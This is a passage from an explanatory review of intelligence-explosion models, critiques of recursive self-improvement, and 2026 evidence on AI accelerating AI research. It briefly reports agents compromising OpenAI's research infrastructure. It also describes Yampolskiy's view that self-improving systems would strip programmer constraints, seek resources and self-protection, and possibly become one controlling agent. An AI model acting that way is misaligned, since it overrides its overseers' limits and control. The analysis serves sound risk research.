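Eth and Davidson also discuss retraining. Training a leading AI system can take months, and if every improvement requires a new system, each round of improvement takes at least that long. They answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, developers could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the system larger. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. They consider an explosion on fixed hardware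 reasonably likely, but are not confident either way.

### Estimates from 2026

Davidson has since extended the model beyond software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A little automation in other sectors might therefore matter a lot if software alone is close to the threshold for explosive growth.

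Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production has the highest odds, but according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, it also has the longest delays. Software has the shortest, because training a model takes less time than building a chip factory.

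Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI questions the assumption in Jones's model that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he points out that this assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

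AI's capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly for an explosion to happen. If AI can do only half the research tasks, people still have to do the rest, and under Tadepalli's assumptions even unlimited AI labour would speed up research only about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370-fold. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, companies have to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

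Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above 1, but both ranges extend below it. An explosion happens in 49% of his simulations. The result depends most on how fast software efficiency is really improving. An explosion happens in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power that companies need for experiments and training, so the 49% is not a complete forecast. The capability figure also relies on METR's time horizons, which may be a poor guide to research ability.

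In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply the return to research by how much greater efficiency raises AI's capability and by how much greater capability raises research output. Progress accelerates without more hardware or people if the product is above 1. They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year.

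Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. By their estimates, the self-improvement loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain is only 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach the threshold. They add that the effect of each point seems to be growing, so AI could still cross the threshold soon.

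These estimates conflict less than they appear to. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI helps while people still do much of the research, whereas Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI did all of it. The feedback loop could easily be too weak for an intelligence explosion now but become strong enough once AI does all the research.

The more serious problem is that nobody knows how fast software efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models that range from threefold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples every year, a threefold gain in efficiency implies a return of 1, while a tenfold gain implies 2.1. For pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate lower gains of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which imply returns of about 0.8 and 0.4. The choice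 of estimate alone can therefore determine whether the model predicts a fizzle or an explosion.

### How long each generation takes

Jones's equation, like Bostrom's, assumes that every gain takes effect immediately. Ord compares the real process to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough because we often don't notice them, but in AI research one step may take months.

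In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published on 28 August 2026, Ord proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if it can grow without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. It isn't enough for them to approach zero. If generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving every time, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, so that the hundredth takes 12/100 of a month, the total grows without limit. The first hundred generations take just over five years, and the first thousand take about seven and a half.

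If generation times shrink too slowly, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. Suppose every generation takes a month and squares the capability of the one before. Starting from 2, capability goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after five months it is above four billion. Capability is still finite at every date, even though it doubles 16 times in the fifth month alone, or more than once every two days.

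Under the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, faster-than-exponential growth always leads to a singularity. Ord concludes that when returns increase, growth is normally faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, because the time between generations probably can't fall to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, while designing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI system might improve its scaffolding, the software around the model, in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

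This also limits what Eth and Davidson's answer about retraining can show. Ten halvings would cut a three-month training run to about two hours, and developers probably couldn't keep halving it for long after that. Shorter training could sustain an acceleration for a while, but probably not to infinity. Eth and Davidson don't need it to, since they also expect physical limits to stop the growth eventually.

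Suppose that each doubling in Solomonoff's series is one generation and that no generation can take less than three months.

| Time | Capability with no minimum | Capability with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

A minimum doubling time of three months removes the singularity, because growth eventually becomes exponential, with capability rising sixteenfold every year. But it delays a thousandfold rise by only about 15 months, from just under four years to five years and three months.

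Ord thinks a real explosion might go through similar phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at the speed of human research, and would accelerate as AI shortened each generation. It would then settle into much faster exponential growth and level off as capability approached some limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes similar later phases, in which the length of the development cycle begins to limit growth when research is very fast, and increasing difficulty can then end that growth.

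The same paper shows that companies which share their improvements can sustain a loop together even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose every improvement at one company leads on average to 0.6 further improvements there and another 0.6 at a rival that learns of it. Each improvement then leads to 1.2 more in total, so the number of improvements grows with each round. If the companies kept their work secret, each improvement would lead to only 0.6 more, and progress from this source would die out at both.

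### Recognising an explosion

The two columns in the table are identical for the first three years and nine months, so nobody who measured only capability during that time could tell which one would go to infinity. Ord argues that this is a general problem, because whether growth ends in a singularity depends on how improvement continues at every future level. Measurements over a limited period can therefore neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation.

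Accelerating growth is not always the start of a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year but would never become infinite. Progress might also accelerate for a while and then stall, however strong the feedback loop was at first. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both initially need the same amount of computing power, perfecting one can at most halve the total needed.

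Measurement error makes this worse, because small differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency, for example, is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Ord still treats a measured return above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how the return is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

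Self-improving AI can be dangerous without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and had no other effect on the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old speed. Ord expects faster AI development to leave safety research and society's ability to respond further behind. The speedup would also widen the gaps between companies, since a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a lead of two and a half years at the old speed.

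## Limits and bottlenecks: Yampolskiy and later critics

Growth models usually sum up the obstacles to self-improvement in one number, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In 2015 Yampolskiy listed the obstacles separately, drawing on physics, logic and software engineering. Some would limit how intelligent a machine could become, and others would only slow its progress. A limit on intelligence offers little protection if it is far above the human level.

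### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Yampolskiy distinguishes between self-modifying, self-improving and recursively self-improving software. Self-modifying software rewrites its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. Self-improving software gets better at its task. A genetic algorithm, for example, tries many settings for a program and keeps the best ones, but the underlying method stays the same and the gains soon run out. Recursively self-improving software would also get better at improving itself, and could repeatedly replace its whole method with a different one.

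Under this definition, a system that buys more memory has not improved itself recursively, but one that invents a faster kind of memory might have. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. He called research with ever better software tools "indirect" improvement at most, because the scientists themselves stay the same.

Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement is stricter than the usual one. He writes that a truly recursive system would avoid diminishing returns, and its improvements would become more substantial over time. An AI system that did all the research on its successors but gained less each time would not qualify. He called the possibility of such software unproven partly because his definition already includes most of what an intelligence explosion requires.

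### The obstacles he collected

Computers need matter and energy, and signals inside them cannot travel faster than light, so physics limits how much they can compute. Some tasks also have a perfect solution. Researchers have found one for checkers, so no future machine can play it better than a program that uses that solution. For some other problems, no program can solve every case, and many more problems probably take too long to solve exactly once they become large.

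Yampolskiy also reports a limit proved by Matt Mahoney. Suppose a program writes its successor without outside information, and each successor does the same. Anyone who has the first program can recreate the millionth by running the process a million times. A full description of the millionth program therefore needs little more than the first program and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that such programs could gain very little knowledge.

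This matters less than it seems to. A real AI system can gain new information by reading, running experiments and observing the results. Even a closed system can become much more capable without gaining information in Mahoney's sense. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but people took centuries to learn to play well.

A self-improving system would also have trouble determining whether a change was an improvement. If a new version plays better chess but worse poker, the system needs a way to weigh the gain against the loss. It also needs to test for intelligence greater than its own, which Yampolskiy considers an unsolved problem. Small bugs that do no immediate harm could pass from one generation to the next until together they caused a breakdown or led the system to misjudge its successors.

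A system might also be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot work out how its own brain operates. Yampolskiy suggests that the intelligence a machine needs to understand itself might grow exponentially with its complexity. But a machine could still improve itself by trying changes and measuring the results, as engineers already do with neural networks they don't fully understand.

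Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program seems unable to solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. In the same sense, the programmers of Deep Blue could already beat Kasparov before they built it. This proves too little to rule out an intelligence explosion, because a machine that counted as superintelligent only because it could build a superintelligence would be just as important to us.

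The table sorts the main obstacles by their effect. Yampolskiy gives no figures for the last column, so its entries are rough judgements.

| Obstacle | Effect | Where it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, matter and the speed of light | Caps computing power | Far above the human level |
| Perfect solutions | Cap ability at a particular task | Near the best human play in simple games, unknown for science |
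| Problems that no program can solve | Cap ability at those problems | At every level, for people as well as machines |
| Testing for greater intelligence | Slows the climb | Just above the level of the tester |
| Accumulated errors | Slow the climb or end it | After many generations |
| Failure to understand oneself | Could stop the climb | Possibly at or below the human level |

### Why the limits do not reassure him

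Yampolskiy concludes that we are probably very far from the upper limits, with "plenty of room for improvement at the top". A self-improvement process that eventually stopped could still produce what we would call superintelligence.

In his convergence theory, he also predicts that self-improving systems that started from different designs would arrive at the same one. If intelligence has a maximum, they would all eventually reach it, then shorten their code to run faster until each found the shortest program with maximum intelligence. He expects the result to resemble a version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, that a real computer could run. He allows that systems might not converge if intelligence has no maximum, if several programs tie for the shortest, or if the systems specialise in different environments.

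In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a shorter paper from the same year, Yampolskiy adds that the goals of self-improving systems would converge too, because acquiring resources and protecting oneself help with most aims. He thinks the result could be a single agent in control of everything.

The theory has two weak steps. First, shorter code is often slower. A program that tries every possible answer takes only a few lines to write and may never finish. Second, systems with the same design don't necessarily act as one, since two copies of a chess program can play against each other. If two systems need the same resources, having the same goal may bring them into conflict.

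Self-improving systems could be dangerous whether or not they converge. A proof that a program is safe applies only to that particular code, so each rewrite calls for a new proof. Yampolskiy also expects that as a system becomes more rational, it will remove constraints its programmers built in. Several of his obstacles to self-improvement make safety even harder to ensure. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent. If a machine required such a proof before building a successor, it might never build one. If it relied on tests instead, it could keep improving, but its successors might have different goals, so the obstacle would threaten safety more than progress.

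### The exchange with Walsh

In his 2016 essay, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh expected machines to surpass us within 30 or 40 years, but thought it improbable that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. In his reply, Yampolskiy presents Walsh's six arguments alongside similar ones from his own 2015 paper and answers both sets.

Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one does it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people still had to improve deep learning itself. Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. He still calls Walsh's argument probably the strongest objection, because nobody knows whether continued improvement is possible.

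Yampolskiy's reply follows from the definition of superintelligence, but Walsh's argument is harder to answer for machines that are not yet superintelligent. Later evidence counts against Walsh. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, which found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. The gain is small, but it came from a learning system improving how such systems learn.

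Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, on which a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that a computer can. But so could an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory, so the thesis does not explain what is special about human intelligence. A better answer is that people currently design the machines, and machines can take over that work once they have the ability it requires.

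Walsh says there is little reason to think the limits of intelligence lie far beyond us, while Yampolskiy says they may be too distant to matter. Neither has much evidence about the quality of thought, but there is more to say about its speed. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* cites Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds, even if its thoughts were no better than ours.

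Walsh adds that no increase in intelligence will make unsolvable problems solvable. Yampolskiy answers that superintelligence doesn't require solving them, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Walsh concedes that AI often handles hard problems with methods that work well in practice and fail only in the worst cases.

Despite their papers' opposing titles, Walsh and Yampolskiy both expect superhuman machines, and neither expects infinite intelligence. They disagree about whether people or machines will do most of the work of developing that superhuman intelligence. Walsh thinks we may have to program much of it "painfully ourselves", which would make the effects on society less dramatic.

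### Felten's logarithm

Even if intelligence had no upper limit, an explosion could also fail to occur if greater intelligence helped only a little with design. On the Princeton CITP blog, Felten supposes that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so each tenfold rise in intelligence adds the same amount to the speed of progress. Over time T, intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly.

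The table compares this rule with proportional returns, which make growth exponential, and with no feedback. Human intelligence is 1. Progress in every column starts at about 0.35 a year, the rate at which proportional returns double intelligence every two years. The logarithmic column uses 1 + ln I, where I is intelligence, because ln I alone would make the starting rate zero.

| Rise in intelligence | Proportional returns | Logarithmic returns | No feedback |
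|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 7 years | 11 years | 26 years |
| Hundredfold | 13 years | 65 years | 290 years |
| Thousandfold | 20 years | 430 years | 2,900 years |

With logarithmic returns, a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person improves its successor only about eight times as fast as the first machine did. Logarithmic and proportional returns give similar results at first, so we could not tell from early progress which rule was correct.

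Felten bases his view on computational complexity, the study of how much more people can compute with more resources, and on his chess example. The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Felten answers this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), arguing that Elo is the natural scale because chess officials adopted it. But they adopted it to rank human players, so their choice is weak evidence for how to measure a machine's ability to design.

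His other reply is that progress in chess will soon stop, whatever scale we use to measure it. He cites an estimate that a perfect player would have a rating of about 3,600, and thinks the program AlphaZero may have reached 3,500. Programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so they had perhaps two years of progress left. Machine design may have a limit too, but we cannot infer from chess how far away it is.

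We can use the growth models in the previous section to test the logarithmic rule if we apply it to software efficiency. A logarithm grows more slowly than any power, so the rule corresponds to an exponent of about zero in Jones's equation. The return to research would then have to be 0.5 or less. That is the bottom of Eth and Davidson's final range, and their estimate for computer chess itself was 0.8. Felten's rule therefore implies much lower returns than most of the data on software do, although those data come from a limited period and measure efficiency, not intelligence.

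Felten also doubts that growth could be faster than exponential. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he writes that virtually nothing in nature or society grows that way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. Christiano agreed that such growth must eventually slow, but asked whether output might first grow by 10% or even 100% a year.

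### The slowest part of the process

Thorstad takes another argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a project takes ten months, and AI can do nine months' worth of the work instantly. The project still takes one month, so it goes at most ten times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work without limit, the whole process runs at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast.

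This assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli assumes that plentiful work on some research tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others, so the resulting limits, sixfold and 370-fold, are higher. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Greatest speed-up if nothing can make up for the rest | Greatest speed-up under Tadepalli's assumptions |
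|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 130,000-fold |

Thorstad writes that even a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, which is true if the bottleneck never shrinks. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over a growing share of tasks but never all of them, and an explosion can still occur if the share left to people falls fast enough. We therefore need to know which parts of AI research will stay slow whatever AI learns to do.

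Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and some surely are. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code that runs on a chip is 50% efficient, its speed can at most double. But they also report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match an early language model, GPT-2, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Neural networks were already decades old in 2019, so a method's age is weak evidence that it has little room left to improve.

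Thorstad's physical constraints apply mainly to hardware. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at smaller sizes quantum effects interfere with them. Packing more of them into a chip takes more energy, which can overheat the chip. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and someone has to mine the materials and generate the power. Thorstad accepts that AI might speed up some of this work, but not that it could make all of it thousands of times more efficient overnight.

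These constraints are good reasons to expect hardware to improve slowly, but they do not keep machines near the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on very little power. Companies can also buy more chips when individual chips stop improving quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, though they warn that shortages of electricity and capital may slow this growth. A software intelligence explosion, by definition, needs no new hardware.

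### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Even a software explosion needs computing power, because researchers test ideas by training models. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most researchers might be waiting for their experiments to run.

Researchers might get round this by thinking harder, either to choose experiments more carefully or to predict from small experiments how a large model would behave. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra labour can keep raising output indefinitely, but if it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power eventually stops the rise. The table shows what this means if labour and computing power are equally important at the start.

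| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.89 | 16-fold | About 325-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 330-fold | Unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power became cheaper relative to wages, a company that could easily replace labour with it should have bought much more of it per employee, while one that needed the two in fixed proportions should have kept the ratio about the same.

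Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that limited computing power would not prevent an explosion. Their second gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The models give different results because the first counts raw computing power and the second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest AI models. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. But the largest AI models grew so quickly that each experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The main question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If AI became steadily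 better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, the bottleneck would ease even if the second model describes the past correctly.

The data cannot show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split, with experiments taking 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year and final training runs only 10%. A constant fraction of any size would not affect the elasticity, but a changing one could make both elasticity estimates wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be "badly wrong" because their assumption keeps the number of large experiments fixed.

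They also checked their results by varying the data and methods, and described the results as similar in every case. One check matters more than they suggest, because calculating the price of computing power differently lowered the first model's elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. As the table shows, though, an elasticity just below 1 still allows an enormous speed-up before the limit takes effect.

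Later work has not settled the matter. A 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

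AIs that do research also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably thought the extra labour was worth more than the experiments it gave up. But it did not give the starting share, and the first AI researchers may be worth much more than later ones.

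### How fast people and organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, whose November 2026 essay was mentioned in connection with Dreyfus, hold that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey consistent with this view, in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

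This is a strong reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than AI does, but a weaker reason to expect AI research to be slow. An AI company can reorganise its own research without waiting for hospitals, and its staff know the technology well. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy grows much more slowly.

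Organisations outside the company could still slow the loop. Regulators could require people to approve research that AI could do alone. Building more data centres also depends on chip makers, power companies and planning authorities, which an AI company cannot reorganise. Slow institutions would therefore hold back hardware growth much more than software growth. If software alone were enough for an explosion, a company could have systems far beyond the human level while most workplaces had barely changed.

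## Whether AI already speeds up AI research

If AI companies can speed up their own research before the rest of the economy changes, the first signs of an intelligence explosion should appear inside those companies. AI systems would do a growing share of the research, each researcher would make more progress, and each new model would take less time to develop than the last.

AI could do much of the work of AI research without making research much faster, however. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI makes coding five times faster. In a 100-hour project, coding would take 8 hours instead of 40, and the other work would still take 60. The project would take 68 hours, so research would be about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, research would be only 1.7 times as fast. The time between models might not shrink at all if it depends mainly on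 how long training takes, or if each advance needs more research than the last.

### Experiments on programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to reduce the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%.

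The trial's result is now dated, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than today's models. They also knew their projects unusually well. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include a slowdown of up to 9%.

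METR considers these figures unreliable because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from taking part. Some participants worked on other things while their AI agents were running, which made it hard to know how long a task had taken.

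People's own estimates are higher. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for tasks that were hardly worth doing before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

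### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives unusually detailed figures from inside an AI company. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI.

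Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on an earlier staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

In the example with 40% coding, researchers do the same mix of work as before, so they produce about 1.5 times as much of everything, including code. To produce eight times as much code, they would have to change what they do, as Anthropic's engineers seem to have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it without Claude.

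Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates how much more research an eightfold rise in code represents. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that they divide their time sensibly. In the simplest version of the model, research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose, or code that is barely useful. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

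AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers produce 2.5 times as much and computing power stays the same, progress is about 1.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar change. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, or about one agent running day and night for each person. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown too, so researchers might have run more experiments even without the agents.

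OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of help. People intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI gives no figure for the overall speed-up, and it expects progress to accelerate less than these measures do.

### AI improving AI

The clearest example of AI doing AI research by itself is a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scale used, 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing power.

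The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so Claude did not build a better version of itself. AlphaEvolve came closer to self-improvement, though its gain, the 1% saving in training time described earlier, was much smaller.

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These numbers depend on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as savings in real training. But they show that AI is now far better than people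 at one part of AI research.

It is less clear how good AI is at deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The figure for the best model five months earlier was 51%. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

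### Is progress getting faster?

The best evidence on overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. As a result, outsiders cannot check some of METR's reasoning.

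METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. All these figures assume that a one-point gain represents about the same improvement anywhere on the index.

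METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7. This matches the figure from Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's formula, but both figures rest on rough guesses, so the agreement is not strong confirmation.

There is less evidence that development cycles are getting shorter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos only two months after that. Todd adds that the jump to Mythos could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might be unable to repeat. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible told the company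 in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly.

Release dates are a poor measure of generation time because a company can release the same progress in larger or smaller steps. A model can also exist weeks before its release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but METR had tested an early version by 23 September. People can also decide to slow the cycle. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

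### Computing power, money and staff

Progress can speed up without any feedback from AI if a company gets more chips, money or researchers. But these resources can explain an acceleration only if they grow faster than before. In the growth models discussed earlier, resources that grow at a constant rate produce steady progress, and computing power was already growing quickly in 2024.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Growth in the compute used for experiments could still explain it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute to test their ideas. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of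 the acceleration below 50%.

Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. If AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. If AI doubles the labour but the company buys no extra compute, progress becomes only 1.46 times as fast. AI by itself therefore accounts for less than half of the increase when both double.

One could reply that AI caused the company to buy the extra chips, so their effect should be attributed to AI too. That would still be a feedback loop, but it would depend on money and chip supplies as well as software, and it would be slower than a pure software loop. Governments could also restrict it by limiting research compute, a policy Tadepalli thinks his result supports.

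Staff numbers raise the same problem. Doubling the number of researchers has roughly the same effect as making each of them twice as productive, so we cannot tell from total output which happened. Anthropic's figures for code per engineer avoid this problem but have the others already mentioned. The most convincing evidence would come from a company that kept its staff and research compute fixed for a year while using better and better AI.

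### Anthropic's threshold

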